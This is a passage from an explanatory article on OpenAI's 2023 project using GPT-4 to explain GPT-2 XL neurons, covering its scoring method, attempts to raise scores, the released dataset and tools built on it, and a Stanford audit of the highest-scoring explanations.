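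In Singh and colleagues' work on BERT, GPT-3's explanations scored higher than human ones, but the score was different from OpenAI's. They had a model write new text to fit each explanation and measured how much more that text activated the unit than unrelated text did. An explanation can do well on that test by naming one thing that activates the unit, whereas OpenAI's score also depends on predicting where the neuron is inactive.

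### Dull neurons and interesting ones

OpenAI wrote that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited neurons scoring at least 0.8, and the explanations it gives as examples support this. They include "days of the week", "color-related words", four-digit years and reflexive pronouns such as "themselves". A reader can usually tell whether such an explanation applies by looking at a single word, which makes the neurons easy to simulate. This also fits with most of the high-scoring neurons being in the early layers.

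The neurons that OpenAI's researchers singled out as interesting mostly depend on context:

- Steven Bills found a "pattern break" neuron, which responds when a sequence goes wrong, as in 1, 2, 3, 5.
- Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron, apparently much like the unit in EleutherAI's example of an explanation that is too broad.
- Mossing found neurons for similes, which are comparisons such as "as quiet as a mouse".
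- Pichat and colleagues also list a neuron for "together" when it follows "get", one for things done correctly, and one that is active when the next word is likely to be "from".

Pichat and colleagues say the simile neuron responds to phrases of certainty or confidence, which does not match its name. They may have combined two of OpenAI's examples.

Some of these neurons would look polysemantic to anyone who read only the words that activate them. The pattern-break neuron might respond to a number in one text and a letter in another. The "from" neuron responds to words that come before "from", such as "away", "different" and "suffering". Each neuron still has a single short description, based on how a word relates to the words before it or to the word likely to come next. To find that description, an explainer has to look beyond what the active words have in common. OpenAI also experimented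 with explanations based on the next token, which would suit the "from" neuron.

OpenAI reported finding many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well. Sorting neurons by score is therefore a poor way to choose which ones to study, since many of the top neurons respond to simple word categories and some of the more revealing ones score lower.

Explanations were also often too broad. Gao was the first on the team to notice this. Pichat and colleagues say that GPT-4 tended to name a general category when a narrower one would have fitted the data better. The Decoder's example of an explanation, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", is loosely worded, since "characters" alone could cover most of the names in a novel. GPT-4's prompt contained no counterexamples, which probably contributed to the problem.

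### OpenAI's possible reasons for the low scores

OpenAI suggested several reasons for the low scores, but the scores alone don't show which of them apply. One was that neurons "could be highly polysemantic", and another was that some might represent concepts humans have no name for. In either case, a better explainer would not help much if it were still limited to short phrases.

OpenAI also thought that GPT-4 was not good enough at the task. This is the best supported of the three reasons, because the contractors' explanations were better and more capable explainers got higher average scores.

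According to a May 2023 TechCrunch article, which the Korean site Mobiinside translated, many neurons responded to five or six different things with no recognisable pattern. In other cases, GPT-4 failed to find a pattern that was there. Jeff Wu, who led the project with William Saunders, told TechCrunch that the work showed GPT-4's weakness in this area.

These failures can be hard to tell apart. For example, someone who had not noticed the broken sequences might well have described the pattern-break neuron as responding to several unrelated things.

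Later summaries sometimes present OpenAI's suggestions as established causes. Keller and Eisenmann write that the explanations failed for most neurons partly because many neurons do not correspond to concepts people can understand, and that polysemantic neurons make interpretation harder. OpenAI wrote only that neurons "could" be like this. Polysemantic neurons do exist, but we can't infer from an average score of 0.15 how many of GPT-2 XL's neurons are polysemantic.

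## OpenAI's attempts to raise the scores

OpenAI changed one part of the method at a time to find out why the scores were low. It had GPT-4 test and rewrite its own explanations, tried weaker and stronger models, and trained new models with different kinds of neurons. It also searched for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons.

### Testing explanations on counterexamples

An explanation based only on top excerpts can be too broad. *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University, gives the example of a neuron that responds to "not all". An explainer that reads only the top excerpts may conclude that it responds to "all".

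OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its own explanation of a neuron. For the explanation "all", one might be "We ate all the bread". OpenAI ran the new sentences through GPT-2 XL, recorded the neuron's activations and had GPT-4 use them to revise the explanation. If the neuron is inactive on "all the bread", GPT-4 can narrow the explanation to "not all".

OpenAI reported that revising explanations raised their scores, but did not say by how much in its announcement. The work also produced a negative finding. In their list of contributions, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao and Dan Mossing with investigating it.

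Revision may improve explanations more than it improves scores. Top-and-random scoring often fails to penalise an explanation for being too broad, and in those cases GPT-4 can't raise the score by narrowing the explanation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a later OpenAI paper, describes broad explanations as having good recall but poor precision, meaning that they cover most of the text that activates the unit but also a lot of text that doesn't. The paper calls precision "extremely expensive" to evaluate with GPT-4 as the simulator.

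Revision is also much better at narrowing an explanation than at finding a missing meaning. To test the explanation "all", GPT-4 only has to write ordinary sentences containing the word. If the neuron also responded to Korean text, GPT-4 would have to guess this before it could write a sentence to test it. A higher score after revision is therefore evidence that the first explanation was too broad, but revision does little for polysemantic neurons. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) still described automatic explanations as too broad and as neglecting multiple meanings, and proposed a better way to choose counterexamples.

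### Stronger explainers and simulators

OpenAI hoped that explanations would improve as language models did. Steven Bills's tests of different explainers bore this out, though the gains were slow.

According to *用 AI 來解釋 AI*, human explanations averaged only 0.18, and GPT-4's averaged 0.15. EleutherAI later found that language models' explanations were similar to people's, so this gap seems to have closed while the larger problem remains unsolved.

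Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers. With OpenAI's prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.096 on randomly chosen neurons and GPT-4 averaged 0.121. With a simpler prompt, which gave the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, GPT-3.5 scored 0.125 and GPT-4 scored 0.124. GPT-3.5's lower score with OpenAI's prompt was apparently due more to the prompt's layout than to the neurons.

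When fewer than 20 percent of the activations in an excerpt were above zero, OpenAI repeated the active tokens after the full list to help the explainer focus on them, according to *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining large language models"), a set of Chinese reading notes on OpenAI's paper.

Larger simulators did better but did not match people, and a rough formula shows how much their mistakes could have lowered the scores. If the simulator's mistakes are unrelated to the neuron's true activations, then

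score = r* × ρ

where r* is the score the explanation would get from an ideal simulator, and ρ is the correlation between the actual simulator's predictions and the ideal ones. If ρ is 0.8, the human average of 0.18 would rise to only about 0.23 with an ideal simulator. For it to rise to 0.8, ρ would have to be as low as 0.23, meaning that GPT-4 hardly followed the explanations at all. That is hard to believe of a simulator that reached 0.8 or more on over a thousand neurons, even if many of those were easy. The simulator probably explains some of the low scores, but not most of them.

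### Made-up neurons with known answers

William Saunders suggested testing the explainer on made-up neurons known to have a short explanation, which OpenAI called neuron puzzles. Henk Tillman wrote the activation patterns by hand, each to fit an interesting explanation chosen in advance. A wrong answer therefore can't be due to the neuron lacking a short explanation, and researchers can leave out the simulator by comparing the explainer's answer directly with the correct one. Rajan Troll also solved the puzzles to provide a human baseline.

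Lee and colleagues tried 19 of these puzzles on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with three attempts at each. They used another model to turn every explanation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. With OpenAI's prompt, GPT-4's explanations had an average similarity of 0.856 to the correct ones, and GPT-3.5's had 0.842.

These numbers overstate how good the answers are, because this measure gives high values even to poor matches. When Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's explanations with the ones OpenAI had published, the average similarity was already 0.817 for random neurons and 0.882 for the thousand neurons with the highest scores. The average for GPT-4's puzzle answers is about midway between the two. Its answers were evidently related to the correct ones, but we can't tell from the average how many were right, since "all"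 and "not all" would probably count as very similar. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was also small, about two standard errors.

Some real neurons are clearer evidence of GPT-4's limits, because a person found a short explanation that GPT-4 missed. *用 AI 來解釋 AI* gives two examples, both neurons whose activity depends on the preceding words. One responds to text that follows a spelling mistake, but GPT-4 described it as finding "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", an explanation that scored 0.14. The other is the pattern-break neuron, which GPT-4 explained as "numbers, ordinal terms, and possessive constructions".

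### Training models with different neurons

Better explainers would not help if the neurons themselves were the problem, so OpenAI trained models with activation functions other than GPT-2's GELU and reported that this improved the scores. Jeff Wu ran the experiments. Gabriel Goh suggested one of the functions, a sparse one that leaves only a small share of the neurons active on each token. Pichat and colleagues also list sparsity among the factors that raised scores.

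Sparse activations may give neurons clearer meanings, since a network that can use only a few neurons at a time is less able to spread each feature over many. But they could also raise scores without making any neuron's meaning clearer, because sparsity sets small activations to zero. A GELU neuron has many small activations, which no short explanation will predict. If these account for half of the variance, an explanation that predicts everything else perfectly can score only √0.5, or about 0.71.

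*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a summer 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives some evidence that this second effect is small. It applied OpenAI's scoring method to Pythia-70M, a small language model from EleutherAI. Removing the weak activity of random directions in an MLP layer did not noticeably change their top-and-random scores. But random directions may have no clear meaning, so removing noise could still matter more for neurons that have one.

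OpenAI did not report in its announcement how large the improvement was or whether the new models became worse at predicting text. Evidence from other projects is mixed. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found little or no loss in performance with their activation function. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* studied models with sparse weights instead of sparse activations, and found that models of a given size became easier to interpret but less capable as more weights were set to zero.

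Changing the activation function may also have a drawback that would not show up in performance or explanation scores. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a LessWrong post about Elhage and colleagues' paper, discusses the possibility that SoLU lines some features up with neurons while making the remaining features harder to study than before. Researchers who looked only at the neurons could then wrongly believe they understood the whole layer. OpenAI would also have had to retrain GPT-2 XL to use a different activation function.

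### Searching for explainable directions

The remaining option was to leave GPT-2 XL unchanged and explain something other than its neurons. OpenAI's researchers were less cautious about polysemantic neurons in the paper than in the announcement. In a passage that *大语言模型的解释* quotes, they wrote that "the typical neuron appeared quite polysemantic". If superposition is the reason, some directions in the same layer should be easier to explain than individual neurons.

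Leo Gao had the idea of searching for them and ran all the experiments. A direction has an activation on each token, just as a neuron does:

a = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₆₄₀₀n₆₄₀₀

Here the n's are the activations of the layer's 6,400 neurons and the w's are the weights that define the direction. Atkinson and Feucht describe a search that starts from random weights and alternates between two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the direction and simulates its activations, as it would for a neuron.
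2. The search adjusts the weights so that the direction's true activations correlate better with the simulated ones.

The second step keeps the simulated activations fixed. The score then depends on the weights through ordinary arithmetic, so the search can calculate the gradient of the score, or how much it changes with a small change in each weight. The search moves the weights along this gradient, and GPT-4 then explains the new direction.

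A layer of three neurons is enough to show how this can work. Suppose each neuron responds to two unrelated words:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 + neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| car | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| tea | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the search has reached neuron 1, which GPT-4 explains as "the word 'cat'". If each of the three words makes up one percent of the text, a simulator that predicts activity only on "cat" scores about 0.70, because neuron 1 also responds to "car". The explanation stays fixed while the weights of neurons 2 and 3 change to raise the score. The gradient is negative for neuron 2's weight and positive for neuron 3's. Changing these weights from 0 to −½ and ½ raises the score to about 0.95. At −1 and 1, the direction responds only to "cat", and the score is 1.

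OpenAI tried the search on layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the directions it found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

The same explainer and simulator did far better on other units from the same layer, as one would expect from superposition. This is good evidence that GPT-4's weakness was not the only reason for the low scores.

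The comparison with 0.147 is still uneven, because the search selected directions for their high scores, while 0.147 is the average over all neurons. Only about 1.5 percent of neurons score above 0.718, but that is about 96 per layer on average, so selecting the best neurons would also have produced a high average.

A search with 6,400 adjustable weights can also overfit. Ten excerpts contain only 640 tokens, and some set of weights will usually match any list of 640 numbers exactly, even a meaningless one. A high score is therefore informative only on text that the search did not use to set the weights. Even on new text, a direction that picks out a common word may show only that the layer contains enough information to identify the word, not that the model uses that direction as a unit.

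Top-and-random scoring can also give a high score to an explanation that doesn't predict which tokens within an excerpt have higher activations. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* found directions in Pythia-70M's running state that were active across whole excerpts full of numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" separated these excerpts from random ones but did not predict the differences between tokens within them. Suppose a direction's activation alternates between 6 and 10 in the top excerpts and is 0 in the random ones. A simulator that predicts 8 for every token in the top excerpts and 0 elsewhere scores 0.94. A search that maximises the score may well favour directions like this.

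A high correlation also does not mean that an explanation preserves a unit's effect on the model. In *大语言模型的解释*, neuron explanations with a correlation score of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.6 on top and random excerpts combined, and 0.3 on random excerpts alone. A direction can evidently be easy to explain even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and in many settings the resulting directions got explanation scores similar to those from trained models.

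Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the search also did not have to account for the whole layer's activity. It could return a set of explainable directions that missed most of that activity, and their average score would be just as high.

Directions that researchers find without using explanation scores are a fairer test of superposition, because nobody selected them for being easy to explain. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* used a simple sparse autoencoder to find 2,048 directions in an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the same number as the layer had neurons. In the sample it scored, these directions scored higher on average than single neurons and random directions. Directions from two standard statistical methods did not beat the neurons. The autoencoder directions' scores were still far from perfect, partly because GPT-4's explanations could be too narrow. For example, GPT-4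 described one direction as responding to the dollar sign, but the direction also responded to pound and euro signs, and the explanation scored 0.38.

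## The released data and its early use

OpenAI's experiments did not produce good explanations for most neurons, and the company hoped outside researchers would find better ones. Bills and colleagues therefore published GPT-4's explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, along with recorded activations, a website for browsing them, and the code for generating and scoring explanations.

### What the files contain

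Each neuron has five files of its own, which makes about 1.5 million files in total.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Activations | Excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token, and some basic statistics |
| Explanations | GPT-4's explanations, their scores, and the simulated activation for each token |
| Related neurons | The neurons in earlier and later layers with the most positive and most negative connections |
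| Related tokens, by activation | The tokens with the highest average activation, and those averages |
| Related tokens, by weight | The tokens with the most positive and most negative input and output weights |

The activation files contain the top excerpts, a completely random sample, and random samples from several quantiles, or bands of activation strength. The quantile samples are useful for checking GPT-4's explanations, which it wrote after seeing only top excerpts. An explanation that fits the strongest examples but not the middle bands describes only part of what the neuron responds to.

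OpenAI also published lists of neurons that its researchers found interesting, with preliminary descriptions. Steven Bills prepared the open-source version of the code. Nick Cammarata and William Saunders did most of the work on the neuron viewer, a website that shows each neuron's explanation and activations.

OpenAI grouped neurons with similar explanations so that readers could browse them by subject. In *9th May 2023*, a blog entry from the day of the release, Willison (2023) quotes OpenAI's description of the method. OpenAI used one of its models to turn each explanation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, clustered the lists, and had GPT-4 name each cluster. Because the groups depend on GPT-4's explanations, most of which scored poorly, two neurons in the same group may have little in common.

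### How strongly neurons and tokens are connected

OpenAI calculated the connections between neurons from GPT-2 XL's weights, without running any text through the model. Every neuron takes its input from the running state and adds its output to that state, so two neurons are strongly connected if the earlier one mostly changes the numbers that the later one weights heavily.

OpenAI used three formulas, each a sum over the 1,600 numbers of the running state:

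| Connection | Strength |
|---|---|
| Earlier neuron to later neuron | Σ oᵢ gᵢ wᵢ |
| Token to neuron | Σ eᵢ gᵢ wᵢ |
| Neuron to token | Σ oᵢ fᵢ eᵢ |

Here o stands for the sending neuron's output weights and w for the receiving neuron's input weights. The token's embedding, e, is the list of 1,600 numbers that represents the token in the model. GPT-2 XL uses the same list when the token is in the input and when calculating how likely the token is to come next. The terms g and f are fixed multipliers from the model's rescaling steps, with g applied just before the receiving neuron's MLP and f at the end of the model.

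GPT-2 XL has about 46 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, so OpenAI listed only the strongest connections for each neuron. Anyone can calculate the others from the model's public weights.

The formulas leave out part of the rescaling step. Before it applies the multipliers, the model subtracts the average of the running state and divides by its standard deviation, σ. What the earlier neuron directly adds to the later neuron's weighted sum is therefore

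a × Σ (oᵢ − ō) gᵢ wᵢ / σ

where a is the earlier neuron's activation and ō is the average of its output weights. Since σ varies from token to token, the same connection can have a larger effect in one sentence than in another.

They also leave out the GELU curve. Suppose the earlier neuron adds 6 to the later neuron's weighted sum. The later neuron becomes strongly active if the sum would otherwise be 0, but stays inactive if it would otherwise be −10, because the sum then rises only to −4. The list of connections is the same in both cases.

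Most importantly, the formulas leave out everything between the two neurons. A signal from layer 10 to layer 40 can also travel through the 30 attention steps and 29 MLPs in between, which may strengthen it, cancel it or turn it into something else. The formulas also leave out a neuron's effects on later tokens, which pass through attention. The token-to-neuron formula has a similar limitation, because attention changes the running state before it reaches even the first layer's neurons.

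Even so, unlike GPT-4's explanations, the output tokens give a clue to what the neuron does for the model. If the period neuron in OpenAI's example directly helps to capitalize the next word, capitalized words should be among its strongest output tokens.

### What outsiders can recompute

The files contain the true and simulated activations for every token in the scoring excerpts, so anyone can recalculate a published score without using GPT-4. Chen did this for 400 neurons and matched every score to within floating-point rounding error.

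Chen also found that each file lists the five top-activating excerpts first, so users can separate them from the five random ones and calculate a random-only score. With only five excerpts, that score would be unreliable for many neurons.

The released files do not include ablation scores, but outsiders have most of what they need to calculate them, because GPT-2 XL is public and the files include the simulated activations. Those activations cover only the scoring excerpts, so calculating ablation scores on other text would require simulating the neuron on that text too.

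Testing a new explanation is harder because OpenAI did not make GPT-4's token probabilities available. A new explanation that is better than GPT-4's may still score lower if researchers use a different simulator. To compare the two fairly, they have to score both with the same simulator.

Outsiders cannot exactly repeat the search for top excerpts, because OpenAI never released all of GPT-2's training text. One early user complained that OpenAI had published recorded activations without showing how to extract them from a model, and that the example notebooks did not run. The files are on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and other users changed the code to work without an Azure account.

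### Two known problems with the data

SourcePulse, a site that summarises public software projects, mentions an error in the GELU function that OpenAI used to run its GPT-2 models. As a result, the activations differ slightly from those of the original implementation, and someone who runs GPT-2 XL correctly on one of the published excerpts should not expect to get exactly the same values.

The error probably had little effect on the explanations, because OpenAI rounded the activations to a scale from 0 to 10 before giving them to GPT-4. If a neuron's maximum is 5.0, each step on that scale is 0.5, and a shift of 0.01 would change only about one rounded value in 50. The scores should not change much either, since they depend mainly on the largest activations. Small errors can build up over 48 layers, though, because each layer uses the output of earlier layers.

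OpenAI later released similar data for GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of the model, but used a different method, so the results are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL. Any difference between the two datasets could be due to the method rather than the size of the model, so comparing them is not a reliable way to check OpenAI's finding that larger models are harder to explain.

### Reactions in May 2023

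Willison called the paper "fascinating". On LessWrong, the response in the discussion thread *New OpenAI Paper* was friendly but doubtful. The first commenter was reassured that OpenAI was doing this kind of work but did not expect much from this method.

The same commenter suggested a more ambitious version. Researchers would analyse a few neurons by hand and record every step. They would then give GPT-4 the written procedure, data-analysis tools and access to GPT-2's weights, and have it repeat the analysis on all the other neurons. If this produced too much data to read, they would use the same approach on the results.

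Automating neuron explanations could fail if every neuron needed a different kind of analysis, because there would be no general procedure to follow. It could also succeed but produce only "a cute mountain of data" with no particular value, if researchers had already learned everything useful from the first few neurons.

Another commenter asked why a concept should line up with a single neuron when the model could use any direction. One reply was that the activation function treats each neuron separately. If two concepts share a ReLU neuron and one of them pushes its input below zero, the output is zero and information about the other is lost. Training therefore somewhat favors keeping concepts on separate neurons, though this does not rule out superposition.

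Commenters also disagreed about whether explaining a model requires a more capable one. One thought it does, because a more intelligent system uses more sophisticated methods. Another replied that a larger network has more parts, but each part need not be more complicated. A neuron in layer 32 may be very hard to describe in terms of the original text but simple to describe in terms of the neurons in layer 31.

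OpenAI's results don't settle this disagreement. Its explanations described every neuron in terms of the text, so both sides would expect lower scores in later layers. To test the second view, researchers would have to explain neurons in terms of earlier ones. The connection lists are a starting point, but they leave out attention. The explanations of the earlier neurons would also have to be much better than most of GPT-4's.

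### Neuronpedia

Later in 2023, Johnny Lin launched Neuronpedia, a website that turned explaining neurons into a game. Lin had left a startup and was looking for a way to contribute to AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put Lin in touch with Saunders, who informally advised Lin on which tools might be useful. Lin built the first version in about three weeks, using OpenAI's data and code as well as Neuroscope, a collection of texts that strongly activate neurons.

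Players read texts that activated a neuron, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote a better one. Neuronpedia scored new explanations automatically, so players could try to beat the one written by a model. Lin personally paid about 24 cents for each score, so players could submit only three new explanations a day at first, and later ten. At that price, scoring one new explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $74,000.

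The players noticed some of the same problems as OpenAI. One wrote that many neurons responded to specific keywords or turns of phrase, while the automatic explanations described vague topics or feelings. Another found that an explanation about personal emotions clearly did not fit the texts, but struggled to write a better one. These are impressions from a few volunteers, who could see other people's explanations before giving their own. Some worried that this would bias their answers.

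Neurons with several meanings were a problem for the game. A player could join two meanings with "or" and get a score for the combination, but Lin thought this would become unwieldy with four or five meanings. If players submitted each meaning separately, votes would split among explanations that were all partly right. Several researchers told Lin that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain, and some offered directions they had found with sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia later became a tool for researching such directions.

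### DeepDecipher

*DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) presented a website that shows OpenAI's explanations next to data from other projects. The website covered 25 models but had OpenAI's explanations only for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Programs could also request the data for any neuron, which saved researchers from repeating compute-intensive calculations.

For GPT-2 XL, the most useful addition was Neuroscope's data. Neuroscope lists the 20 texts that activate each neuron most, selected from 9 billion tokens, compared with the 3 to 4 million that OpenAI used. Each text is 1,024 tokens long, 16 times the length of OpenAI's excerpts. Readers can therefore check GPT-4's explanation against rarer examples and see whether the neuron tracks something over a whole page.

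This only partly guards against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. Neuroscope's sample for the GPT-2 models is much larger, but the text is similar because it comes from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Garde and colleagues also acknowledge that all the methods on their site rely on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, which may not represent its usual behaviour.

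DeepDecipher also included the token graphs of Foote and colleagues, at first only for one small model. In that model, the graphs showed eight neurons that responded to "apple". Five responded to the company, two to the fruit, and one was unclear.

### What is still in use in 2026

Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's data to test new prompts, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited the highest-scoring explanations. In late 2026, Chen used the data to test the scoring method.

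OpenAI has done little to maintain the code. In April 2026, SourcePulse listed the latest change as a year old. Neuronpedia publishes its own updated version, which was available from the Python Package Index in May 2026 with a note that it is not officially affiliated with OpenAI. The paper by Bills and colleagues was still online in June 2026.

Neuronpedia also still offers OpenAI's method of writing explanations, under the name *oai_token-act-pair*. It uses OpenAI's original prompts, which Lin modified to support newer models and longer texts. The name refers to the prompt's layout, which pairs each token with its activation. By 2025, people were mostly using the method on directions from sparse autoencoders, with explainers such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

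Neuronpedia still has pages for individual neurons in GPT-2 small. In May 2026, one page showed two explanations of its neuron. GPT-4 Turbo had described the neuron as responding to personal names or locations. GPT-5 had described it as responding to mentions of a particular basketball player and to repeated numerals or similar patterns of characters. Neither explanation had a score, so visitors could not tell which better predicted the neuron's activations.

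## September 2023: an audit of the highest-scoring explanations

In September 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and three colleagues at Stanford University published *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which used OpenAI's released data to audit the company's best results, the explanations that scored at least 0.8. They found that neurons often did not activate on what their explanations described, and often activated on other things. They also found little sign that GPT-2 XL used the neurons as the explanations suggested. William Saunders and Henk Tillman of OpenAI had discussed the design of the tests with them.

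### Turning an explanation into a claim that can be false

OpenAI's score is a matter of degree, so it does not say when an explanation is wrong. Huang and colleagues read each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron activates on all the strings it describes, and on no others. For a neuron a, an explanation E and a set of test strings Q, the claim is

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in ⟦E⟧, for every q in Q

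where ⟦E⟧ is the set of strings that E describes. For the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", this set includes "2000" and "2003", but also phrases such as "the year before 2002". It is infinite, because there is always another way to refer to a year, so a test can only use a sample. A small one might be the four years plus "pizza" and "$5.75", which should not activate the neuron.

The claim is wrong if the neuron is inactive on "2001", which the audit calls a Type I error (a false prediction), or active on "pizza", which it calls a Type II error (a missed activation).

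### Building the test sentences

Huang and colleagues drew 300 explanations at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. To look for false predictions, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and write a sentence around each one. For the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "crucial" and "neglect". They then checked whether the neuron was active on each word or phrase in its sentence. For a phrase of several tokens, they used the highest activation among them.

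To look for activations that an explanation missed, the auditors searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 which strings fitted the explanation. In one example, they had a list of 20 words and the explanation "color-related words". GPT-3.5 picked out "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue". The other 15, which included "phoenix", "grandchildren" and "narrow", would count against the explanation.

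Each word appears only once in that list, however common it is in the text. If the other lists were similar, a word that activates a neuron once in a million tokens counted as much as one that activates it far more often. The test could then make a neuron look less consistent than it is on ordinary text.

The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent of them valid. GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on explanations about spelling, because it processes tokens and has no direct access to their letters. For those explanations, the researchers used a simple pattern-matching program to identify the strings that fitted. They also removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

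### Precision and recall

The audit summarises the errors with two standard measures:

precision = (strings that fit the explanation and activate the neuron) / (all strings that fit the explanation)

recall = (strings that fit the explanation and activate the neuron) / (all strings that activate the neuron)

False predictions of activation lower precision, and missed activations lower recall. EleutherAI also treats an explanation as a classifier that needs high precision and high recall. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only if both are.

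The 300 explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. On average, the neurons were inactive on more than a third of the strings that should have activated them according to the explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the strings that did activate them. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired the explanations with random neurons, so the explanations contain information about their neurons. Huang and colleagues still thought relying on them for practical work would be risky.

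The audit was stricter than OpenAI's claim about "top-activating behavior" requires, because it counted any activation above zero. OpenAI had rounded activations below a twentieth of the neuron's maximum to 0, so GPT-4 had no chance to explain them. But the low threshold also helps the explanations in one respect, because even a very weak activation on "Thursday" counts as a success for "days of the week".

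Another of the audit's experiments suggests that the threshold was not the main problem. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, adds a constant, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. With only one neuron, the result is w × a + b, which is positive when the activation a is above −b/w (for a positive w), so training the probe amounts to choosing a better threshold than zero. This raised the average F1 score only from 0.56 to 0.60. The training did not directly maximize F1, so the best threshold might do a little better.

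They also trained probes on groups of neurons whose explanations were closest in meaning to the one under test, and compared these groups with random neurons from a layer.

| Neurons in the probe | F1, chosen by explanation | F1, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, choosing them by explanation made little difference. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that even a small set of neurons includes most of the relevant ones. The right-hand column also shows that a probe on 16 random neurons did better than one on the single neuron that GPT-4 had explained. Information about these concepts seems to be spread widely across a layer, as one would expect from superposition, although a probe also benefits from learning from labelled examples.

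Among the 300 explanations, those with higher scores from GPT-4 did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). That is less than two standard errors from zero, so it is not good evidence that higher-scoring explanations are worse. All the GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to hide a relationship. The audit did not run this test on explanations with low scores, so an explanation that scores 0.8 may well be better than one that scores 0.2. But within this group, the audit gives no reason to expect explanations that score above 0.9 to be more accurate than the rest.

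### What the errors looked like

Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others. The overall average of 0.64 implies that only about one in eight of the 300 explanations concerned form. The rest were mostly about meaning, where it is easier to describe a slightly wrong category.

One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". It was inactive on some days of the week, in sentences where the day did not follow "on". GPT-4's explanation left out the preposition, which caused both the false predictions and the missed activations. A slightly longer explanation could have avoided many of both.

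Other explanations were too narrow. GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron also responded to large ones. Huang and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences that differed only in an adjective or two. In one pair, the pandemic had either a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The activations had a similar distribution for small and large changes, so the neuron apparently responds to the size of a change, whether small or large. In a sample of 100 explanations with missed activations, the researchers found at least six where the neuron also responded to the opposite of what GPT-4 had described, such as "above" for an explanation about "below".

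Most of the missed activations were harder to fix. The neurons responded to things that were unrelated to the explanation but still formed a coherent group. Polysemantic neurons would behave this way, and Huang and colleagues take it as support for superposition. They base this on reading examples and do not give a percentage. The "days of the week" neuron is a reason for some caution, because weekdays and websites also look like two unrelated meanings until one notices the "on".

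### How a wrong explanation gets a high score

The audit gives a simple example of how an explanation can be half wrong and still score 1. Suppose GPT-4 explains a neuron as responding to "2000" and "2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The precision is 0.5 if the test uses both years equally often. OpenAI's score, however, depends on five top excerpts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the random excerpts does is

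1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If 0.1 percent of excerpts contain "2001", the random excerpts could expose the error in about 0.5 percent of cases. This calculation leaves out the top excerpts, which could also expose it, since a passage that mentions one year often mentions the next.

Even then the score might not fall by much. A single wrong prediction would leave it at about 0.91, as in the "bus stop" example. The score falls below 0.8 only with three mentions of "2001", and the chance that three or more of the five random excerpts contain it is about one in 100 million. Missed activations can also go undetected, because the top excerpts may all involve just one of the neuron's meanings.

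A rough formula gives an idea of how far the two tests disagree. If the neuron and the simulator are each always either fully on or off, and both are rarely on, the correlation is approximately

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

where precision and recall refer to the tokens in the scoring excerpts. An explanation with the audit's average precision and recall would score √(0.64 × 0.50), or about 0.57, on text where errors came up as often as they did in the audit. All of these explanations had scored at least 0.8.

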